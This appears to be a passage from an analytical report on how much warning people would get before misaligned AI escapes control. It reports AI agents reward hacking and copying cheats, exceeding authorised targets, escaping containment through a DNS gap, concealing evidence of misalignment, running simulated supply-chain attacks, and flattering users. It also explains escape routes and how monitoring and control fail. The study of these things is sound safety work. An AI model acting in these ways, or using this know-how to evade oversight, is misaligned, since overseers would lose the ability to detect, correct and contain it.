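Rejecting the cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They could see from the record that the method worked. Warnings from honest agents were more effective when they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated when it did.

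Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The other 191 could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the checker had accepted it. When the planted honest agents gave no warnings, the share of these 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, or from about 21 agents per network to 57. In large teams with nothing to copy, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, a rate that would give two or three per network. Copying doesn't explain the whole difference, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

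Something similar happened without a planted cheater when Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make it trivially true. A shared library automatically published accepted proofs, including the fraudulent ones, and other agents copied the trick. The group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems within an hour and a half of the start, by the times given in Import AI (2026) and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Some agents objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the channel DeepMind had provided for complaints.

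These results weaken any estimate that treats copies as independent, including the 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents acts too soon. They also have opposite effects on the two ends of the window. Cheating that spreads to dozens of agents is easier to notice than a single case, so people may recognise misalignment sooner. But the same spread could lead guards to join in the cheating, and it lets every copy use any working method that one of them finds. That would raise a, whereas a shared mistake would lower it.

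Using different models as guards would help. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold elsewhere. In another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Copying a forbidden coding trick is also much less serious than joining an escape. The Cooperative AI Foundation thinks the July agents were unlikely to find the shared messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages changed their behaviour.

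The habit was fairly easy to remove in Vaid's experiments. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat, and were then given a new problem in the same conversation with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A developer that still controls its copies can restart them with clean records, but it can't do this for copies running on somebody else's computers.

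## Do cyber, persuasion and autonomy give different amounts of warning?

An AI might escape its developer's control by breaking into computers, by persuading people to help it, or by earning money and running copies of itself. Each of these domains has its own doubling time, visible failures and dangerous level. The running example treats them as one ability with one time horizon, so its single window may be an average of several very different ones.

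Suppose hacking, persuasion and independent survival have windows of 8, 20 and 32 months that open on the same day. The average is 20 months, as in the running example. If any one of these abilities is enough for an AI to escape, people have 8 months, and a 15-month response finishes seven months late. If the AI needs all three, people have 32 months, and the same response finishes 17 months early. An AI may need only hacking to get out of a badly guarded computer, but it probably needs more to stay free for months.

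### Nine benchmarks compared

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provided the first broad evidence that domains differ. It estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks covering science questions, competition mathematics, programming, ordinary computer use, video and self-driving. METR mostly combined published scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark gave only one overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its own software tasks, an assumption that can cause large errors.

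In science, mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require an AI to operate websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured by a different method, doubled only about every 20 months. For the running example's 5.6 doublings, the window would be 11 months if horizons double every two months, 34 months if they double every six, and more than nine years if they double every 20.

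If capability doubles every four months, a domain that is 40 to 100 times behind will reach today's leading level in 21 to 27 months. The gap delays that domain's warning window by about two years but does not lengthen it.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slowing. However, people may build benchmarks mainly where they expect rapid progress, and none of the nine benchmarks tested persuasion or an AI's ability to survive outside its developer's control. The comparison is therefore good evidence that warning times can differ between domains, but weak evidence about how long they are for dangerous capabilities.

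A time horizon means very little for some abilities. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a video's length has so little to do with how hard the questions are. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason. Persuasion has the same problem, since an hour-long conversation isn't necessarily harder to conduct or more convincing than a ten-minute one.

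*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a doubling time near the fast end of METR's range. It used 50 mathematics problems that people usually solve by writing short programs. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the best horizon grew from about 5 minutes to 4.3 hours, with a fitted doubling time of roughly 75 days. At that pace, the running example's window would last 14 months. The exact figure is uncertain because only three or four of the problems are longer than the leading models' horizons. Some models also did much better when connected to extra software, so capabilities in a domain can improve without a new model.

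### Cyber

Hacking is the best measured of the three domains. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the 80% time horizon on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

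Those doubling times give windows of 27 to 45 months, all longer than the 20 months from METR's latest software trend. But the doubling times describe progress before spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI had capped the amount of text a model could process, partly to keep horizons measurable. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

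#### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in a long series of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The network is small and weakly defended, and the model starts with access to it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

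AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had compromised it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

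GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

The time between The Last Ones and Zero Energy is one of the few observed intervals between two defined levels of a dangerous capability. Its length depends on which dates count:

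- About five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.
- Seven months passed before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, on 10 to 13 November.
- Nearly eight months passed before the public learned the result.

The first figure is the best estimate of how quickly the capability itself arrived, but it may be too long because AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, and one of them could have broken into it earlier. The other two figures include delays in building the test, running it and publishing the results. If people had treated the April result as a warning and needed 15 months to respond, they would have finished in July 2027, ten months after a model able to break into Zero Energy came out.

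Neither level marks the start or the end of the warning window. AISI instructed the models to attack, so their success was not a sign of misalignment, and breaking into a network is only part of what a model would have to do to escape from one.

Zero Energy was also easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching or responding, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. But unlike a real attacker, the models had no internet access.

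Testing on a single range can also make progress look more abrupt than it is, because a model that can break into a particular network will often do so again. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the same two generations on many separate challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate on challenges labelled hard rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large gain for two months, but far smaller than the rise from no successes to 11 out of 11 on the single range. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

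#### Visible failures and lasting harm

Cyber failures are fairly easy to notice because they leave records on somebody else's computers. The Hugging Face break-in was one of several in summer 2026. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These were recognisable failures in the ordinary sense, so the cyber window was open at four companies before GPT-6 Astra came out.

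However, cyberattacks are becoming a less clear sign of misalignment. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by criminals and others using AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This makes it even harder for an investigator to tell a misaligned model from a criminal's tool.

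Victims of a break-in can rebuild their computers and change their passwords but cannot make stolen data secret again. The spread of hacking capability is also hard to reverse. AISI found that open-weight models, which anybody can download, trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays the same, a downloadable model will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027, and its developer could not withdraw it. AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

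### Persuasion

Researchers measure persuasion by how far people's opinions move. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and 19 models argued positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive model with a control group.

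Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points, so if computation grew ninefold a year, that growth alone would add about 1.5 points a year. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, also found that gains shrank as models grew, in its case with written messages. It compared 24 models and attributed most of the larger models' advantage to coherent, on-topic writing, which the best models already produced almost perfectly.

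Training methods mattered more than model size. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and giving it the right instructions raised it by up to 27%. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. A small open-weight model trained to persuade became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o version.

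These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well be more persuasive. The comparison between size and training is more likely to hold, and it makes the window harder to estimate. One change to a model's training could raise its persuasiveness as much as two years' growth in size, and an estimate based on time horizons would miss the increase.

#### Harm without an incident

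An agent that breaks into a network does something the owner did not allow, whereas a person whose mind is changed by an AI usually thinks they have heard a good argument. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the persuasive effect only because they had a control group, which nobody has in ordinary life.

Even a large effect of AI persuasion on public opinion would be hard to see from outside. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the margin on the change between two such polls is more than 4. An AI that moved 3% of a country from one side of a question to the other might therefore cause no clear change in the polls. Even if the change were clear, it could have many other explanations, including the news.

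Persuasion does leave one trace, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Regular fact-checking of a model's conversations might therefore reveal that something had changed. But a drop in accuracy looks like an ordinary product fault, and a developer could correct it without asking whether the model was pursuing its own aim.

To escape containment, an AI might need to persuade only one engineer to approve a request or one manager to postpone a shutdown. It would not need to change public opinion. The experiments are weak evidence about this, because they measured average effects on strangers who had no reason to be suspicious. If an AI approached 100 employees and each had an independent 2% chance of agreeing to break a rule, the chance that at least one would agree is 87%. But the 98 or so who refused might report it. Attempts to persuade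 trained staff are therefore more likely to give a warning than slow influence over the public, if the AI has to ask many people and they recognise what it is doing.

In the experiments, only about 40% of the effect on people's opinions remained after a month. But a vote or a decision to keep a dangerous system running can outlast the opinion that produced it.

### Autonomy

Autonomy here means an AI's ability to keep itself running without its developer. In AISI's 2025 RepliBench study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models. It had better than even odds of completing a task within ten attempts in 15 of 20 task groups, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest version of each group.

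The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread from one computer to another, and copy weights with only simple protection. But they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of replicating on its own.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models' success rate on self-replication tests at about 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. On the simplified curve p = h / (h + t), the odds of success are proportional to the time horizon. The odds rose about 28-fold, which implies that the horizon doubled nearly five times in a little over two years, or once every five or six months. This conversion is very rough, but it suggests that autonomy was advancing about as fast as hacking. At that rate, the running example's window would last 28 to 34 months.

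Models may go from partial to complete escapes faster than their average success rate per stage rises. If an escape has four stages and a model completes each 60% of the time, it completes all four about 13% of the time. At 90% per stage, that rises to 66%. GPT-6 Astra is also much better at breaking into protected systems than the models in the 2025 study, so it may be able to steal weights that they could not.

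Earning money was a weakness for AI models in 2025. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. That result is old by the standards of AI progress, and the model was trying to be helpful to its customers, which an escaped AI would not have to do.

An AI's failed attempt to survive independently should be unusually easy to recognise. A cloud company would have an account opened under a false identity, a bank might have a rejected application, and the developer might find a copy of its model somewhere it shouldn't be. But these records would belong to different organisations, and perhaps none of them would see enough to understand what happened. Defenders can delete a single copy in minutes, but the harm is much harder to undo once there are many hidden copies.

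The table compares the three domains.

| Domain | Measured growth | What a warning would look like | How reversible the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Horizon doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026, then rose faster | An unauthorised break-in traced to an AI | Owners can rebuild systems but cannot recover secrets |
| Persuasion | About 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computation, with larger gains from training | A reported attempt to manipulate staff, or possibly nothing | Opinions partly return, but decisions may stand |
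| Autonomy | Success on replication tests rose from about 5% to 60% in two years | A false account or an unexplained copy of a model | Easy with one copy, hard with many |

### Does a failure in one domain warn about the others?

A warning sign in one of these areas is probably a warning about the others too, because one model has all three abilities and the same training shapes its behaviour in each. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. A jump in cyber results therefore probably means that the model has improved elsewhere too.

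Bad behaviour can also spread between domains. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The experiment shows that misconduct in code can be a sign of much broader misalignment, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers created the fault on purpose.

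Many dangerous plans also involve more than one domain. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into open-source projects during the simulations. Anyone who caught such an attack in real use would learn about both the model's willingness to deceive people and its skill with code.

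The main argument against treating cyber failures as a broader warning is that a company could fix every one it saw and learn nothing about persuasion. After a break-in, it would naturally replace exposed passwords, isolate the test computers and limit help with hacking. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity requests and extra checks on people who wanted fewer restrictions. Such measures are sensible against misuse and some escapes, but they would do nothing about a model that persuaded its overseers.

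The visible failures may also come from a different fault than the patient misalignment an AI would need to slowly influence its overseers. The July agents' short-sighted rule-breaking is weak evidence about that patient kind. Betley's result suggests the two may be linked, but the model in that study expressed its bad aims freely when researchers asked.

A cyber failure can give people more time to prepare for dangerous autonomy. Suppose hacking reaches 40 hours today, and autonomy reaches it a year later and then doubles every six months. The window for autonomy lasts 34 months, so it closes 46 months from now. People have all 46 months to prepare for the dangerous level of autonomy if today's cyber failure leads them to look for the underlying fault, but only 34 if it leads just to better passwords.

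Failures in other areas account for one year of the nearly four years of warning about autonomy, and could account for all of the warning about persuasion. If persuasion never produces a failure that people recognise, it gives no warning of its own, and people will have only what they are willing to infer from cyber break-ins and stray copies of AI systems.

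## Can misalignment be diagnosed and corrected before capability moves on?

The running example allows 12 months to correct a failure, which leaves a usable window of five months. But correcting a misaligned model can mean stopping the system, changing the behaviour developers saw, finding out what caused it, or preventing the whole class of failure in later models. The time needed ranges from hours to more than a year.

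The table gives one dated case of each job. It converts the time each case took into doublings of 3.6 months and shows how long the running example's usable window would be if the correction took that long.

| Job | Case | Time taken | Doublings | Usable window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | 3 days | 0.03 | 17 |
| Change the behaviour | Agents exceeding their authorised target, July to September 2026 | 6 weeks | 0.4 | 16 |
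| Find the cause | Emergent misalignment, February to June 2025 (partly explained) | 4 months | 1.1 | 13 |
| Prevent the whole class | Reward hacking, April 2025 to June 2026 (unsolved) | More than 14 months | More than 3.9 | 3 at most |

The 3.6-month doubling time is a late-2026 estimate, and progress in 2025 may have been slower. At 4.3 months per doubling, reward hacking would have lasted 3.3 doublings instead of 3.9, which makes little difference to the comparison.

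### Stopping a model and changing its behaviour

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and on 2 May published an account of what had gone wrong.

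This was close to the easiest kind of correction, because the fault arrived with a single update. OpenAI knew roughly where to look and could restore the previous version. Restoring an older model doesn't help if that model has the same fault.

Changing a model's behaviour takes longer, but can still be quick. GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target in the test OpenAI built after the July 2026 break-in. GPT-6 Astra never did so in that test, and it came out about six weeks after OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

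A good result on one test can also reduce the pressure to look for the cause of misalignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, complains that people now expect models to be misaligned and do only enough about it to proceed with the next planned deployment. He welcomes better monitoring and fewer incidents, but thinks they don't fix the central fault if a model will still bypass its restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task.

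### What OpenAI's two pauses repaired

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), and OpenAI announced both measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That day, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to better isolated computers.

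OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the job. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

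A real incident tested the new system on 20 September. An internal research model was practising search on a stored copy of the web, without permission to reach the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

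OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. Training resumed on 1 October. The second pause therefore lasted no more than 11 days, or a tenth of a doubling time.

Between July and September, the time taken to notice an incident fell from ten weeks to 15 minutes. The two incidents were very different, so the comparison is rough, but noticing had been the worst failure in the response, and it improved greatly. Stopping the model was now the weak point. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, built since then, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds after people decide to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself goes down.

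OpenAI now runs frontier training without internet access. It also had its strongest models attack their own containment, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the findings. Even so, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

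The repair took 73 days, or two thirds of a doubling, from the day OpenAI identified its agents to the day training resumed in October. Most of the work was on containment, which protects people whatever a model's aims are but doesn't explain why the models kept looking for ways out. OpenAI also changed its training to reward models for honesty about their own actions and to penalise exploits at more stages. Its September guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue, also cover investigations of misalignment incidents.

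### Finding the cause of emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that followed narrow training on insecure code. They had a good clue to its cause from the start. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The misalignment therefore depended on what the code implied about its writer's character, not on the insecure code alone.

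Four months later, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offered a partial explanation. The researchers compared models before and after the bad training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. They found patterns corresponding to misaligned characters, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. A little further training on harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, could reverse the misalignment.

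The toxic-persona pattern sometimes showed that training was going wrong before tests of the model's answers did. Research into the causes of misalignment can therefore make it faster to notice as well as to correct.

Researchers were still trying to explain emergent misalignment in the summer of 2026. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, from July, found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data acted through the same small set of internal directions, which existed before that training. Blocking those directions throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In August, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) linked the harmful patterns in four open-weight models to web text about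 villains and domination, of the kind models read in their initial training.

This is good evidence about the cause, because researchers could both remove the fault and create it. But 18 months had passed since the first report. At the current pace, time horizons double five times in that period, which is a 32-fold increase. In the running example, a correction that took that long would arrive just after the window closed.

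The July study also found that blocking the disposition during training worked, but editing the model's weights afterward did not remove it. A developer that discovers the fault in a finished model might therefore have to repeat some of the training. Extra training on harmless data is quicker and restores good answers, but it may not remove the disposition behind the bad ones.

Emergent misalignment was also unusually easy to study. Researchers had created it on purpose, knew which data caused it, and could measure it by asking the model questions. A fault that developers introduced by accident, in a model that hid it, would probably take longer to explain.

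### Reward hacking after four doublings

OpenAI's o3 was already prone to reward hacking when it came out in April 2025. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest rate it had recorded for a public model. The 14 months between these dates amount to 3.9 doublings of time horizon, or a 15-fold increase.

The cause of reward hacking is fairly well understood in outline. Reinforcement learning reinforces behavior that scores well, so a model can learn to exploit any flaw in the scoring. Understanding this has not been enough to prevent reward hacking, because each generation of models trains on new tasks whose scoring has new flaws, and a more capable model can find flaws that its predecessor missed.

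Some of the behaviour behind reward hacking is also useful. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and says persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Customers want an agent that tries another approach when the obvious one fails. Developers have to preserve that persistence while teaching the agent which approaches are off limits, and they have not done both reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

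METR's record is strong evidence against assuming that the whole class of failure will be gone within a few doublings of its discovery, but it doesn't prove that developers made no progress. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Longer tasks may also offer more opportunities to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, so low rates are possible, at least in some settings.

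Reward hacking may also contribute to wider misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others that links emergent misalignment to reward hacking in production training. If that link is common, a developer that tolerates minor reward hacking as a nuisance leaves a cause of more serious faults in place.

### When change outruns the response

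Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. They point out that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a new generation arrives every g months and each one brings a new fault that takes r months to correct. On average, r/g faults would then be under repair at any time. With a generation every 2.5 months and a 12-month correction, that is almost five. If generations came twice as often and corrections took just as long, it would be almost ten. A company with enough researchers could work on all the faults in parallel, so the number need not keep growing, but every new model would come out before some earlier faults had been corrected.

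Existing safeguards may protect against these faults in the meantime. A training cluster with no route to the internet can contain a model whether it tries to cheat on a test or escape permanently. A developer can also postpone the next step, as OpenAI did with its largest run in August.

Both defences have limits. OpenAI's safety argument wrongly assumed that the model in the September incident could not reach the live internet. Postponement works only if the developer sees the fault before it needs to rely on the model, and companies use their models internally before they release them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a gap can be unsafe even if it has stopped widening.

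### Could AI do the repairs?

The main hope is that AI will also speed up safety research, so that corrections take less time as capability grows. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and considers this crucial for its safeguards to keep up.

To correct misalignment in time, safety research has to speed up about as much as the rest of AI research. Suppose AI progress in the running example is twice as fast, so that the window lasts 10 months instead of 20. If people still take three months to notice the failure and 12 to correct it, they finish five months late. If they correct it in six months instead, they finish with a month to spare.

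Some safety work has already become much faster. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and learn from the attacks that succeed. It is particularly good at prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that another model will read. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. In September, automated monitoring took 15 minutes to do something that OpenAI's staff had failed to do for weeks in the summer.

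Models have become harder to attack over the same period. On OpenAI's tests of known prompt injections in search and tool use, the robustness score rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores show that a well-defined weakness can shrink quickly from one generation to the next, but not how much of the improvement came from automated attackers.

All of this work can be tested quickly, for example by checking whether an attack gets through or whether a model reaches the internet. Developers can therefore let AI make thousands of attempts and keep what works. There is rarely such a quick test for why a model is misaligned, or for whether a repair has removed the cause.

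### Work that is hard to check

AI speeds up research least where people can't easily tell good work from bad. One example from safety research is the evaluation designs that METR judged useless in November.

The problem is worse if the AI doing the research has the fault it is supposed to correct. Suppose a developer asks a reward-hacking model to lower another model's rate of misaligned answers on a test. It could remove the cause of the misalignment, or it could train the other model to recognise the test and behave well during it. Both produce the same score, and the second is probably easier. People would have to check the work themselves, and faster AI research would not by itself speed up their checking.

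The same doubt applies if later models misbehave less visibly than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether models are behaving better or evading the monitors, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

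OpenAI avoids penalising what models write in their chains of thought, because doing so might teach them to hide their intentions there. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune (2026) that the company had designed its training to minimise that risk. The policy makes a fall in visible misbehaviour somewhat easier to trust as a sign of real improvement, though a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what it is doing.

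Researchers can make some of this work easier to check by planting a fault. If they train a model to misbehave in a known way and ask an AI to find the cause, they can check its answer against the cause they planted. The studies of emergent misalignment relied on planted faults, which is one reason their results were so clear. The method is promising, but an AI that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones, especially in a model that has learned to hide them.

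The force of the objection depends on how much of a correction is easy to check. Suppose AI makes the easily checked part ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Cotra thinks a roughly tenfold gain in research labour would also keep AI progress at twice its former pace, so the window again lasts 10 months. If half of the 12-month correction speeds up, the whole correction takes 6.6 months and is ready about two weeks before the window closes. If only a quarter speeds up, it takes 9.3 months and comes two months too late.

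The break-even share is about 45%. It would fall to about 22% if automated monitoring cut the time to notice from three months to two weeks.

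## How much warning would slowing development buy?

If developers cannot make repairs any faster, they can slow the progress that the repairs have to keep up with. In the formula W = N × T, slowing increases T, the time per doubling. If developers halve the pace of progress when the window opens in the running example, each doubling takes 7.2 months instead of 3.6, and the window grows from just over 20 months to just under 41. A pause does not change T, but it lengthens the window by as long as the pause lasts.

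A slowdown lengthens only the part of the window that remains, so each month that developers wait before halving the pace reduces the time gained by a month. A 12-month pause adds 12 months whenever it starts, provided the window is still open. The table uses the usual allowance of three months to notice a failure and 12 to correct it.

| Change | Window (months) | Usable window (months) |
|---|---|---|
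| None | 20 | 5 |
| Half the pace from the start | 41 | 26 |
| Half the pace from month 3, when people notice | 38 | 23 |
| Half the pace from month 10 | 31 | 16 |
| A 12-month pause | 32 | 17 |
| Half the pace from the start, but the correction also takes twice as long | 41 | 14 |
| A 12-month pause in which work on the correction also stops | 32 | 5 |

Extra time helps only if people use it. If safety researchers stop work during a year-long pause too, they finish the correction a year later and gain nothing. Slower progress could also delay the correction, for example if researchers need the next model's help. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were short, but the company used them to repair its containment.

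### The proposals

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the American government. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. The project sees this as a stopgap because staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

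Compute floors, which set minimum shares of a company's computing power for particular uses, would let some development continue. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so auditors would instead check that the company published the code and results from its safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would have to publish the work where its competitors could read it.

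A lag would allow only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would mainly reduce how much AI speeds up the research. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest model's is between five and six times as long as that of a model from nine months before. The lag would also delay when AI could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

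The project prefers a cap on risk, if government can run it well. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. (American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.) A fixed share of computing power slows progress most at low levels of capability, but the project thinks time is most valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety work. A risk cap would also reward a company for choosing a safer design. But it relies on estimates that nobody can check, and a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked.

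Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a milder slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. It proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next.

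Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks developers should stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic's offer to a car slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 near a cliff in fog.

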